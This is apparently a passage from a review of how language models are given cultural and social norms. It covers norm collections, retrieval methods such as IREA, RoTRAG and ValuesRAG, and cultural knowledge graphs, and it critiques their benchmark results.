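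Correctness scores can also favour obvious norms. Ziems and colleagues had several models write the conditions for NormBank entries. Judges marked 61% of the situations written by the best GPT-3 version as correct, compared with 55% of those written by people. GPT-3's situations seem to have been more typical, and people agree more readily about typical cases.

Typical norms are the ones a strong model is least likely to need. They may still work as reminders, but they won't fill gaps in its knowledge. The risk of leaving gaps is greatest for less familiar cultures. Eriksson and colleagues found that even current models understate how much norms vary between societies, so a collection written by a model, or a graph of norms extracted from one, will probably understate this variation too.

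### Missing places, unremarkable norms and old entries

Collections that cover many countries can still devote a disproportionate share of their entries to one. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, found that about 19% of CultureAtlas entries and 25% of CultureBank entries concern the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Even after they combined these collections with two other cultural resources, many relevant facts were missing, so a system could not look them up. Strong models already predict American norms well, so the extra American entries are the least useful.

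Collections can also be unbalanced among countries other than the United States, and across topics. *CultureForest* (2026), a test set of 5,378 items about cultural norms in 53 countries and regions, has 312 items on New Zealand and 262 on Timor-Leste but only 74 on China. It has 1,262 items on etiquette and 66 on family life. So the number of countries in a collection is a poor guide to how much it contains about any one of them, or about the parts of life where people most need advice.

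Some norms are missing because nobody thinks to mention them. Shi and colleagues point out that people post about other cultures when something surprises or shocks them, so CultureBank overrepresents striking differences. Reddit's conflict forums probably have a similar effect on Social Chemistry 101, since people post there to ask who was right in a quarrel. A household robot needs many norms that rarely cause surprise or quarrels, such as putting the mop back after use. NormBank is more likely to include these because its workers started from a list of ordinary settings and behaviours.

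Entries also go out of date. The NormBank workers described life as they saw it in 2022, and Ziems and colleagues have no data on how quickly their norms become unreliable. NormSage's norms apply to the period of the conversation they came from, and one of its sources is *Friends*, which ended in 2004. CultureBank stores the years of the comments behind each entry, so a system could prefer recent ones, but its TikTok comments stop in August 2023. Updating a collection is expensive mainly because finding out which of 150,000 sentences need changing requires asking people again.

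### Collecting with local communities

For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues at Google (2026) asked local people directly, but first they collected items automatically for 29 countries. They took items from Wikidata, a public database, and then had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more for each topic in each country. Three local annotators checked the 30% of the model's suggestions that were least popular in web searches, since these seemed most likely to be false, and nobody checked the other 70%. A checked item stayed if even one annotator recognised it, which protects regional customs but also lets in more mistakes.

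For the last stage, the team asked people in Brazil, Germany, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States to contribute items that the other methods had missed. This added roughly 200 new items per topic for these nine countries, which is a lot given that the automatic methods had already covered the same countries and topics. The paper's main text doesn't give the cost of the community work, but describes it as resource-intensive. Limited resources kept it to these countries and three topics (food, clothing and festivals).

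The collection also consists of cultural items rather than norms. An entry such as "kimono" names a garment without explaining when to wear one or who would take offence. Norms would probably take more work to collect this way, because contributors would have to describe when each norm applies and would disagree more often.

Recent human-labelled datasets of norms are small, which suggests how much work they take to build. For *MINDS*, Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025) gathered 31 real conversations between an English speaker and a speaker of Mandarin or Spanish. Eleven annotators marked which kind of norm each turn involved, such as thanking or criticising, and whether the speaker followed it. The labels show how people apply norms in real speech, which most of the large collections do not. However, they cover only two language pairs and do not state the norms as rules that a model could look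 up.

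## Can a model look up the right norm when it needs it?

A collection of 150,000 norms helps an assistant only if software can find the few that are relevant to the current request. Retrieval, which searches a collection and adds the closest matches to the model's input, is a standard way to supply facts. Norms are harder to find, and the clearest gains so far come from tests in which the researchers had already put a suitable norm for every case in the collection.

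### How retrieval works

Suppose someone asks a household assistant for a smoothie at 5am, and the rule about blenders is somewhere in its store. Before any request arrives, a program called an encoder reads every norm and turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder's developers trained it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When the request comes in, the same encoder turns it into a vector too. Software then scores the request s against each norm r by their cosine similarity:

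sim(s, r) = (v_s · v_r) / (‖v_s‖ × ‖v_r‖)

To get the top of the fraction, the software multiplies the first numbers of the two vectors together, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. It then divides by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions matter. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0, which means the two texts are unrelated by the encoder's measure.

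The software ranks all the norms by this score and copies the text of the best few into the model's input. The model receives nothing else from the store.

A system that looks up norms can fail because the search misses the right norm, or because the model receives the right norm and still answers badly. Researchers measure the search by its recall, the share of cases where the reference norm appears among the top one, five or ten results. They measure the whole system by the accuracy of its final answers.

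### Why a norm is harder to find than a fact

A question about a fact usually shares distinctive words with the text that answers it. For example, a question about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia will probably include the word "Ethiopia", and so will the page with the answer. Retrieval works well on questions like this. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested a model on facts about Latin American culture. One retrieval method removed at least 72% of the errors the model made unaided, and ordinary text retrieval did slightly better.

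People tend to ask about conduct by telling a story, but the norm that settles the question is a short, general sentence. Han and colleagues give the example of someone who has stopped contacting a friend after a series of slights. The relevant rule is to keep one's distance from a friend who is consistently disrespectful. The story may never use the word "disrespect", so a reader has to infer it from the incidents. The story will also contain details irrelevant to the rule. In one of the paper's test stories, a man asks to see a photo on his girlfriend's phone while they are watching Harry Potter films, and the mention of the films changes the story's vector even though it has no bearing on the verdict.

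A rule on the right topic can still be the wrong rule, because similarity in meaning doesn't capture who did what to whom. In another of the test stories, the narrator secretly reads a partner's messages. The search returned a rule about leaving a partner who repeatedly violates your privacy. The topic matches, but in this story the narrator violated the partner's privacy. The model that received this rule judged the narrator to be in the right.

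### Rewriting the story and the rule

The usual way to improve a search is to rewrite the query. One established method, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical text that would answer the question, then searches for real texts that resemble it. For norms, that means guessing the rule and looking for similar rules. Han and colleagues argue that reducing a long story to one guessed sentence may lose the detail that identifies the right norm.

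Their own method, IREA, rewrites both sides as a "situation", the context that affects how people judge an act, and a "behaviour", the act itself. They took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that an act gets its meaning from the frame in which people interpret it. For example, refusing a request can be reasonable in one setting and rude in another.

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the stories and rules, using a prompt with three worked examples and an instruction to replace names and particular objects with general categories. The story about the slights became a situation (having a friend who repeatedly treats you disrespectfully) and a behaviour (avoiding that friend). The rule became nearly the same situation, with distancing yourself as the behaviour. The encoder then turned the rewritten versions into vectors, and the search ran as before. The responder still received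 the original story and rules.

Han and colleagues tested this on 1,466 stories from Scruples and 1,818 of the etiquette stories in NormAd. The Scruples stories are real accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the model has to judge whether the narrator's action was right or wrong. With E5, a common encoder, plain retrieval put the reference rule in the top ten for 49.1% of Scruples stories, compared with 54.1% for HyDE and 65.5% for IREA. On NormAd, the figures were 71.0%, 79.6% and 91.1%.

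Most of the improvement came from rewriting the stories. On Scruples, rewriting only the stories gave a top-ten recall of 65.3%, almost the same as rewriting both the stories and the rules. Rewriting only the rules gave 47.5%, slightly worse than rewriting neither. Rewriting the rules as well as the stories increased the share of stories for which the right rule ranked first from 31.1% to 35.5%. It also helped top-ten recall more on NormAd, raising it from 86.0% to 91.1%.

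The choice of encoder matters too. With LLM2Vec, an encoder made from a large language model, plain retrieval reached 86.5% on NormAd, and IREA added only two points. On Scruples, the same encoder reached 48.4% without rewriting, no better than E5, and 72.9% with rewriting. Better encoders may therefore solve norm retrieval for short etiquette stories before they solve it for long, messy stories.

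Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the story about the photo, GPT-4o-mini kept the photo in its description of the behaviour, although the act to be judged was ending a relationship after years of distrust. The search then returned a rule about taking intimate photos of an ex. In another case, the reference rule was to consult a partner before making plans that commit their time. GPT-4o-mini added examples to the rule, such as moving city or changing jobs, which moved the rule's vector away from that of a story about a partner who arranged to use the narrator's leave for an overseas holiday without asking.

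Rewriting takes a modest amount of compute. Each request to rewrite a story took about two seconds and 2,300 tokens. Each rule needs rewriting only once, at about 440 tokens, so rewriting all 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 would take roughly 130 million tokens.

### The gain shrinks without a made-to-measure rule

Finding the right rule more often improved the models' verdicts on Scruples. The table gives the accuracy of two models when given ten retrieved rules, first from the store described above and then from a separate one.

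| Rules in the input | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| Plain retrieval, rules written for the test stories | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| IREA, rules written for the test stories | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| Plain retrieval, separate store | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| IREA, separate store | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| The reference rule itself | 79.0% | 86.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved about two thirds as much as it would have with the reference rule. But Scruples comes without rules, so Han and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each test story. One rule advises ending a relationship with a partner who refuses to trust you despite your faithfulness, which reads like a verdict on the story about the photo. An ordinary norm collection does not contain rules written for the user's own situation.

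The separate store is a better guide to practical use. It held 2,000 rules drawn from different posts, and none of the rules were written for the test stories. With this store, IREA improved Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8 points instead of 14, and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.3 points instead of 6. Plain retrieval did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Even this store suited the test unusually well, because its rules came from the same Reddit forum as the Scruples stories.

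The results on NormAd look much stronger. A single rule found by IREA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 78.8% to 92.9%, close to the 95.3% it reached with the reference rule, even though the rule IREA found was the reference rule only 30% of the time. Plain retrieval ranked the reference rule first for 21% of the stories, yet accuracy was 90.3%, compared with the roughly 82% expected if the other rules had been no help. Many of the other rules must have worked nearly as well as the reference rule, probably because the store held about 24 rules for each country and several described much the same etiquette.

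That is reasonable in itself, since a user doesn't care which of two equivalent rules the software finds, but it makes the test easy. Han and colleagues also left out the stories whose correct answer is "neither". This was sensible given the problems that Singh and colleagues found with those stories, but it removed every case in which the model should recognise that none of the norms it is given applies. An assistant with retrieval would face such cases constantly, because a search for the top ten always returns ten norms, however poor the match.

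Both main stores were also small. Ten results cover 0.7% of a store of 1,466 rules but only 0.003% of a store of 292,000, and a larger store contains many more rules that resemble the right one. Nobody has published IREA's recall on a store that large.

### Searching half a million entries, or the web

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested retrieval at a more realistic scale. They compared how a model answered questions about culture on its own, with a purpose-built knowledge base, and with Google search.

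The store had about 468,000 entries from four sources, but few of them stated norms. The largest part was 239,000 summaries of Wikipedia articles from CultureAtlas, including one about a satirical German political party. Another 199,000 entries named cultural items, in sentences such as "Gangan drumming is an art concept in Nigeria". CultureBank supplied its 23,000 entries, and a dataset called SeeGULL supplied 6,900 stereotypes, labelled as such.

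For each question, the software retrieved five entries by vector similarity. In a "selective" version, the model then kept only the entries it judged relevant. The researchers tried the store with three now-dated models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. Search was available only for Gemini.

The first test, BLEnD, has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and the researchers used about 34,000 of them, covering ten countries. Search improved Gemini's accuracy significantly. On questions about Ethiopia, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.2% with search, while the best version of the store reached 62.9%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own but chose the correct answer, "coffee" (the Ethiopian Coffee football club), with search.

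The store helped GPT-4o mini on BLEnD, enough to put that model slightly ahead of Gemini with search, but it did not help OLMo. Averaged over the three models, the best version of the store was not significantly better than no store (p = 0.09).

On NormAd, search again gave Gemini its best results, whether the question named only the country or also stated a value. The store helped GPT-4o mini when the question named only the country, but when it also stated a value, the model did best with no retrieved text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that the retrieved entries often matched only the country or only the situation in the question. This is a predictable weakness of using a single similarity score, since a match on either one can make the score high.

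NormAd's norms come from a public website, so a search engine could sometimes have found the page a question was based on. That would help a user with the same question, but it is little evidence of how well search works for norms that no website describes.

More recent evidence on search is limited. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) tests reasoning about videos from different cultures, and web search raised GPT-5's score on it only from 42.2 to 44.8. The main obstacle was recognising what the video showed, and a model that can't recognise a ritual can't form the right search query.

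### Search made Gemini stereotype more

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also checked whether the extra text led models to stereotype people. About 4,600 questions each described a person by one trait and asked for the person's nationality. For example, one asked whether someone who is "a fighter" is Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The model could answer with a question mark if it was unsure, and only that answer counted as correct.

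Gemini without retrieval did best of all the combinations tested. With search, it picked the stereotyped nationality far more often, and the drop in its score was much larger than any gain from search on the knowledge tests. The web contains plenty of text that links nationalities with traits, and a model given some of it seems to treat it as evidence.

Although the purpose-built store contained stereotypes, its best version made the three models stereotype slightly less, on average, than they did unaided. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the store's entries begin with "One stereotype of", whereas web pages seldom label the stereotypes they repeat. If that is right, the wording of a stored entry matters as much as its content.

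### People saw no difference in the stories

Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model picks the right fact. To see whether retrieval also improves ordinary writing, the same researchers turned five BLEnD questions and five NormAd questions into requests for stories. One asked for a story in which people of different ages eat together in Mexico and all the guests behave acceptably. They adapted each request to ten countries and had Gemini write stories under three conditions: unaided, with the selective store, and with search.

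Nine people from each country, 90 in all, rated stories set in their own country. For each of the ten requests, they read one story from each of the three methods, without knowing which was which, and scored from 0 to 4 how culturally informed each story was. The scores did not differ significantly between methods (F = 0.18, p = 0.827), and no method did significantly better in some countries than in others (F = 0.84, p = 0.651).

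The null result is unlikely to mean that the study was too small, because the researchers calculated that its design had at least a 99.8% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. With search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked those answers down. Search might have scored somewhat better if the model had always told a story. The store did not have this problem and still made no difference.

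The published stories about the Mexican meal suggest why. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that the two versions written with retrieved text name more dishes and games. But the version written without it also includes mole poblano, and all three describe a warm grandmother presiding over a happy family at sunset. The stories hardly mention how the guests showed good manners, which was the point of the request. In the version written with search, the children listen respectfully to their elders, as they would in a polite family almost anywhere.

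Retrieval gave the models facts about a culture but did not make them write like someone who has lived there, and the researchers conclude that knowing these facts is different from being fluent in the culture. The study was entirely in English and used small models from 2024, so a current model might make better use of the same material.

### Searching by the action

A system can also store each rule with an example of the conduct it governs and search the examples, instead of rewriting a story to make it comparable with a rule. *RoTRAG* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that rates how harmful a conversation is. Its store has 577,900 pairs of an action and a rule of thumb about it. The encoder processes only the action in each pair, so the search compares one description of behaviour with another and returns the rule paired with the match.

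At each new turn in the conversation, a language model summarises what is going on, and the software retrieves the five pairs with the most similar actions. The model uses the rules in those pairs as examples to write a new rule for this conversation, rather than applying them directly. It adds the new rule to the rules from earlier turns and then gives a rating.

Many turns don't need a new rule, so a small classifier first checks whether the current one still fits. For example, if the current rule is not to plagiarise and the user asks whether copying last year's class would be all right, that rule still applies. The classifier agreed with the labels on 86.6% of the validation cases, and its errors were mostly on borderline ones. In one error, the current rule was against taking things without permission, and the classifier labelled a reply suggesting that a hungry person ask others to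 share their food as a change of subject.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on two sets of dialogues. In the first, ProsocialDialog, the model chooses one of five safety labels. RoTRAG raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 37.2% to 40.2%, and that of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 31.4% to 39.3%. In the second, the model rates severity from 0 to 10. GPT-4o mini barely improved, from 26.1% to 26.3%, and Qwen3-14B rose from 20.0% to 23.4%.

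The paper's headline figure is much larger, an average relative gain of around 40% in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. That figure is probably inflated. When there are several labels, F1 depends on whether each label counts equally or in proportion to how common it is. If labels count in proportion, recall always equals accuracy. Recall and accuracy are equal in nearly all of RoTRAG's published results, but on the severity ratings they differ for every rival method that used GPT-4o mini. Some of the comparisons therefore seem to be between F1 scores calculated in different ways. The accuracy figures don't have this problem.

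Without any rules, GPT-5.4-Thinking got only 33.5% on ProsocialDialog, less than GPT-4o mini, a far weaker model, also got without rules. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning ability is not enough and that a model needs outside norms. But the boundaries between the five labels may partly reflect the dataset's own conventions, which a stronger model has no way to infer. Retrieved rules might help a model match those conventions without improving its judgement.

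It is also unclear how much of RoTRAG's gain comes from retrieval. The researchers tested versions with a different way of deciding when to write a new rule, but none in which the model wrote rules without retrieved examples. Stating a rule before giving a rating may account for most of the gain. Five specialists in language models compared RoTRAG's reasoning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on ten cases, and preferred RoTRAG's in 37 of 50 votes. This supports the claim that an explicit rule makes a rating easier to follow, but not that the rule came from the right source.

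### Retrieving similar people instead of rules

Members of a culture disagree on some questions, so there is no single norm to look up. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) retrieves descriptions of people instead. These are based on the World Values Survey, which asked 97,221 people around the world about matters such as trust, religion and politics. For each person, a language model wrote one summary of their background (such as country, age, education and class) and one of their values.

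The task is to predict how someone in a different survey answered a question. The software compares that person's background with all the backgrounds in the store and takes the 100 most similar by cosine similarity. A second model, called a reranker, then processes each of these backgrounds together with the target person's and scores how well they match. This is usually more accurate than comparing vectors but slower, so the system does it for only 100 candidates. The values of the three best matches go into the input. Because the system compares backgrounds with backgrounds, it avoids the mismatch between stories and rules.

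In one example, the question is whether premarital sex is wrong, and the target is a 63-year-old married Protestant man in the United States. The search finds other white American men in their sixties. One is divorced and politically progressive, and another is a moderate who puts family and work at the centre of life. The model has to infer which of them the target probably resembles.

Across six surveys from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa, GPT-4o mini predicted 62.0% of answers correctly with this method. It got 49.7% with no information about the person, and 57.6% when given the person's background and told to play that role. The fair comparison is with the role-play result, so the retrieved values added about four points. The researchers had reduced every answer to agree or disagree, so guessing at random would get about half right. In the Latin American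 survey, the method reached only 50.3%.

A further test suggests that finding better matches would not raise accuracy much. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a summary of a person's own values, based on most of their survey answers, and asked it to predict the rest. The summary came from the same person, so it was in effect a perfect match, but it raised accuracy only from 67.5%, with a demographic profile alone, to 68.9%. The test used different questions from those in the six surveys, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

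The system also retrieves values rather than social norms. It estimates what a given kind of person would say, but a polite dinner guest often needs to know what the hosts expect, regardless of what the hosts privately believe. Its output is closer to a descriptive norm than to advice on how to behave.

### When retrieved norms make answers worse

A poorly chosen norm can be worse than none. In the Scruples test, adding one rule found by plain retrieval lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 70.7% to 68.6%, even though the store contained a rule written for every story. With the separate store, one rule lowered it to 66.3%, and IREA did no better. Qwen2.5-7B improved in all of these conditions. A weak model has more to gain from a hint, while a stronger one may follow a rule that doesn't fit when it would otherwise have judged correctly.

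Retrieving more norms gives the model a chance to ignore the bad ones. With plain retrieval from the original store, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.7% on Scruples when given five rules instead of one. But longer lists include weaker matches. Seo and colleagues got their best averages with three retrieved people, and GPT-4o-mini did no better with ten than with one. On NormAd, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with ten of IREA's rules than with one. The best number appears to depend on the model and on how many relevant entries the store holds, so developers have to find it by testing.

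New norms can also crowd out useful ones over a conversation. Lee and colleagues use a trained classifier to decide when their system should write a new rule. When the system wrote one at every turn instead, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ProsocialDialog fell from 40.2% to 37.5%, about the same as with no rules. They attribute the drop to redundant and barely relevant rules. Skipping turns at random, at the same rate as the classifier, gave 40.0%, so on this test writing fewer rules mattered more than choosing when to write them.

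Retrieved norms may do more harm to open-ended advice than to multiple-choice answers, because a model can build its whole answer around whatever it receives. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest drop. On CultureBank questions, 81.3% of a small model's answers reflected the reference norm, but this fell to between 45% and 50% when the model was given three retrieved norms.

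The obvious remedy is a relevance check, which lets the system add nothing when no entry fits. In Google's experiments, the check improved the store's results on both BLEnD and NormAd, averaged over the three models, although GPT-4o mini did best on BLEnD without it. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that it reduced the problem of half-matching entries only to a limited extent. The same model checked the entries and answered the question, and a model that can't tell which norm governs a situation will also have trouble telling which retrieved norm to discard.

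## Do knowledge graphs help more than plain sentences?

Retrieval copies a few separate sentences into the model's input without showing how they relate. Many customs have several steps, though, and what one person does affects what others do next. A knowledge graph stores these connections along with the customs. Models sometimes do better with such a graph, but it is hard to show that the connections are the reason.

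### What a graph stores

A knowledge graph consists of items and labelled links between them. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, in which the items are actions. Each link is a triple (Aᵢ, R, Aⱼ), meaning that if someone does Aᵢ, then Aⱼ follows in the way the label R describes. Three of the five labels concern the person acting: what they need to do first, what they will probably want to do next, and how the action affects them. The other two concern what other people will want to do next and how the action affects them. For example, an "effect on others" link joins "insults someone" to "feel angry".

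Links joined end to end form a chain, such as this one about breakfast in Indonesia:

looks for breakfast → has lontong (rice cake) → chooses a traditional side dish → finds soto ayam (chicken soup) → orders from a warung (a small food stall)

Each arrow means "will probably want to do next". A separate "effect" link runs from finding soto ayam to enjoying the warmth of the soup. The graph stores "finds soto ayam" only once, so software can start there and follow links to everything connected to it. A list of sentences could contain the same information, but software would have to work out from the wording which sentences belong together and in what order. Order matters for customs such as Indonesian weddings, which involve several steps between the proposal and the marriage.

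None of the five labels means "ought". The graph mostly records what people tend to do and, unlike NormBank, doesn't mark whether a behaviour such as skipping the lontong is acceptable. An "effect on others" link can imply disapproval, as with the insult, but a model has to infer that.

Three of the labels come from ATOMIC, a 2019 collection of if-then statements about the causes and effects of everyday events and the intentions behind them. A fixed graph covers only the events someone wrote down, so COMET, from the same year, trained a language model on ATOMIC's triples to write plausible new ones for other events. Both mostly reflected Western life.

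### How the chains come out of GPT-4o

Tonga and colleagues built their graph entirely from what GPT-4o had learned in training. The graph covers China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, with 65 everyday subtopics such as greetings, wedding gifts and mourning clothes.

They first asked GPT-4o for as many if–then statements as possible about one subtopic in one country, each with one of the five labels. They then asked it to expand the "next" links by adding steps between the two actions and by continuing the chain after the second. For example, it added lontong and the side dish between looking for breakfast and finding soto ayam. If a new action closely resembled one already in the graph, software used the existing one, which joined the two chains. The process ran for three rounds, with at most six continuations of each action kept for the next round.

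The researchers did this in English for all five countries, and in the local language for every country except England. After they removed duplicates and malformed entries, the English graphs had 37,363 links and the local-language graphs had 16,709. The English graphs contain about 33,000 actions, so each action has little more than two links on average, about as many as a step in a simple chain. The graphs therefore have few of the cross-connections that would most clearly distinguish them from a list.

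### Were the English chains better?

Two native speakers from each country, who had lived there for at least ten years, judged 50 chains per language. They marked whether each link was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether the chain as a whole made logical sense. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, first for the English version and then for the local-language one.

| Country | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent chain |
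|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9% / 85.2% | 80.8% / 59.1% | 70.2% / 59.9% |
| Egypt | 89.2% / 82.8% | 56.9% / 13.4% | 96.1% / 89.9% |
| Indonesia | 81.0% / 70.7% | 40.0% / 42.1% | 72.2% / 73.9% |
| Japan | 88.3% / 83.4% | 72.7% / 55.9% | 42.9% / 63.9% |
| England | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

The English links were more often correct in all four countries that had both English and local-language versions, and more specific in three of them. The local-language chains, however, were slightly more coherent across those four countries, at 71.9% against 70.4%. Tonga and colleagues conclude that English chains are more coherent on average, but this depends on including England, which has only an English version. The English chains for Japan may have scored badly partly because they averaged 18 steps, compared with 4 in Japanese, which gave more chances for mistakes. Length can't be the whole explanation,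 since the English chains for Egypt were nearly as long and scored 96.1%.

Tonga and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o writes better links in English because it was trained on less text in the other languages. That plausibly explains why the English links are more often correct, although they did not test it. The English links may be more specific for another reason. English texts about Egypt probably favour customs that strike outsiders as distinctive, as the posts behind CultureBank do. Modern Standard Arabic is also used in many countries, so prompts in it may bring out customs that those countries share.

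Raters also checked 30 links about weddings and death in each version of the graph for stereotypes and unfair generalisations. They reported a problem in 20% of their judgements of the Japanese-language links, and in no more than 8.3% for any other version. Tonga and colleagues call the graph a research prototype and advise against using it in products without careful thought about these risks.

### Small gains on questions, larger ones in stories

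Tonga and colleagues tested whether the graph could help weaker models by giving parts of it to 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. For each question, software retrieved either five single links or one chain and added the result to the input as text. For comparison, the models also received five statements from Mango, an earlier collection of separate cultural facts that researchers extracted from a language model.

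| Text added to the input | Indonesian questions | Arab questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five Mango statements | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Five links in English | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| One chain in English | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five links in the local language | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| One chain in the local language | +1.2 | −1.2 |

These are average changes in percentage points, with the questions asked in English. According to the paper's abstract, English chains produced the largest gains, but text in the local language did best on both tests. Chains and single links scored within 0.2 points of each other on the Indonesian questions, and chains did worse on the Arab ones. When the prompts were in Arabic, every kind of added text lowered the average score on the Arab questions.

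Individual models' results varied widely around the averages. Adding five Arabic links raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Arab questions from 49.3% to 59.6%, but lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B from 57.3% to 42.9%. Six of the 12 models scored between 33% and 35% without help, which is about chance with three options. Cultural links may not help a model that can't handle the questions at all.

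The story test gives better evidence for chains. Three of the models wrote five-sentence stories in English about 25 subtopics set in China, Egypt or Indonesia, and two people per country rated them from 1 to 10. The average score for cultural relevance across models and countries was 6.7 without help, 7.0 with Mango statements and 7.9 with a chain. Every combination of model and country improved with chains. Coherence rose from 8.0 to 8.6, although the two raters often disagreed about it.

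A sequence of customs may help a small model write a story because a story is also a sequence of events. The advantage over Mango could instead come from better content, since the researchers did not test single links from their own graph in stories. Results in the local languages were mixed. Chains raised the cultural relevance of Llama 3.1 8B's Indonesian stories from 4.7 to 6.3 but did not improve its Arabic ones. Google's larger study found no such benefit when a stronger model wrote stories with retrieved cultural facts.

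### Feeding the graph to a network

In these tests, the responder received the links as text. *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* (Pujari and Goldwasser, 2024) presents a model that processes the graph itself. GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of the norms in about 23,000 Chinese conversations from television shows, online forums and chats. People familiar with the culture then grouped similar descriptions into 35 "norm concepts". For the concept "respect for authority", they recorded the settings where it applies, who should show respect, who should receive it, and what a violation looks like. Software extended their groupings to cover 64% of the descriptions.

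The graph links each conversation to its lines of dialogue, its setting, the speakers' relationship and the relevant norms. Conversations that involve the same concept link to the same item, so a family quarrel and an office dispute can both connect to "respect for authority". A language model turns each item into a vector, and a graph neural network repeatedly updates each vector using the vectors of linked items. This gives the vector for a line of dialogue information about the norms linked to its conversation. The network then uses that vector to predict things such as the speaker's emotion.

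Across six tests of emotion, sentiment and the purpose of a remark, the added context raised the graph network's F1 score by an average of 2.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which received the context as text, gained 3.0 points. With context, the graph network had the best score on two tests and Llama on the other four. The graph network has about one sixteenth as many weights as Llama, so it did well for its size. But the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison doesn't show whether the graph format helped.

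The gains may not come from the norms either, because the context also included facts about the setting and the speakers. The labels for whether someone in a conversation had violated a norm were also unreliable. People agreed with only 66.1% of them, even after automatic checks.

### Weighing each norm inside the model

*Social Norms-Grounded Machine Ethics in Complex Narrative Situation* (Shen, Geng and Jiang, 2022) compares a specialised way of combining norms with simply adding them as text, though it does not use a graph. Its system judges who is in the wrong in a story. A model trained on Social Chemistry 101, following COMET's approach, writes several norms for each sentence of the story. The system gives each norm a weight between 0 and 1 according to how closely it relates to the sentence. It mixes the weighted norms into its representation of the words, then focuses on the most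 important words to reach a verdict. A reader can see which norms had the most weight.

One test was to pick the worse of two briefly described actions. RoBERTa, a small, older language model, had an F1 score of 72.4 without norms. Adding the norms as text raised this to 73.4, and removing the irrelevant ones raised it further, to 74.2. The full system scored 75.0. Most of the gain therefore came from relevant norms in plain text, and the specialised design added less than a point, or roughly 17 of the 2,360 questions.

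On long stories from Reddit, the full system scored 37.3 with a larger version of RoBERTa, compared with 30.5 for the best earlier method. Shen and colleagues could not test the plain-text version on these stories because the stories and norms together far exceeded RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens. Current models accept much longer inputs, so one practical reason for the specialised design no longer applies.

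### The same content as text

A fair test of graphs would give one model the same norms once as a graph and once as sentences. None of these studies does that. Mango differs from the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph in content as well as format, and Pujari and Goldwasser changed the model along with the format.

Poulenard and colleagues come closest to testing this, though they tested cultural facts rather than norms. They used a language model to convert 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles about Latin American culture into a graph. They then gave Qwen2.5-3B different kinds of help in answering multiple-choice questions about the articles.

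| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 60.2% |
| A connected part of the graph, as text | 73.1% |
| Separate triples, as text | 75.6% |
| A connected part of the graph, with a trained network | 89.7% |
| Passages from the articles | 93.4% |

Ordinary passages did best, even though the trained network had learned from other questions in the same test and the passage system had not. The links between items seem to have added little. When the graph was supplied as text, a connected part of it did worse than separate triples. Replacing the trained network with one that averaged the items and ignored their links lowered accuracy only from 89.7% to 89.5%.

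The main problem was that making the graph lost information. When the software searched only the correct article for each question, passages scored 96.7% and the graph 90.3%. However, the graph used about 875 tokens per question instead of 2,814, and it beat passages on questions about food, 93.0% to 87.4%. The test also favoured passages because each question required only one article, and a graph's links should matter most when an answer depends on several facts.

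Research outside the study of culture offers some evidence for that. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which graph retrieval was 13.4% less accurate than text retrieval on a general set of factual questions, but improved reasoning by 4.5% on questions that require several facts. It also took 2.3 times as long. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) cautions that researchers have built and tested these systems in such different ways that the overall comparison remains unclear.

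Studies conflict on whether models do better with knowledge graph triples or prose. *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer* (2023) found that models struggled to interpret triples and did better when another model had rewritten them as prose. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) found that triples worked better for questions that depend on many facts. *CoTKR* (2024) found that simple rewriting lost information while more careful rewriting improved the answers, which likely explains the conflict. These experiments used older models and factual questions, so they don't settle which format works better for norms.

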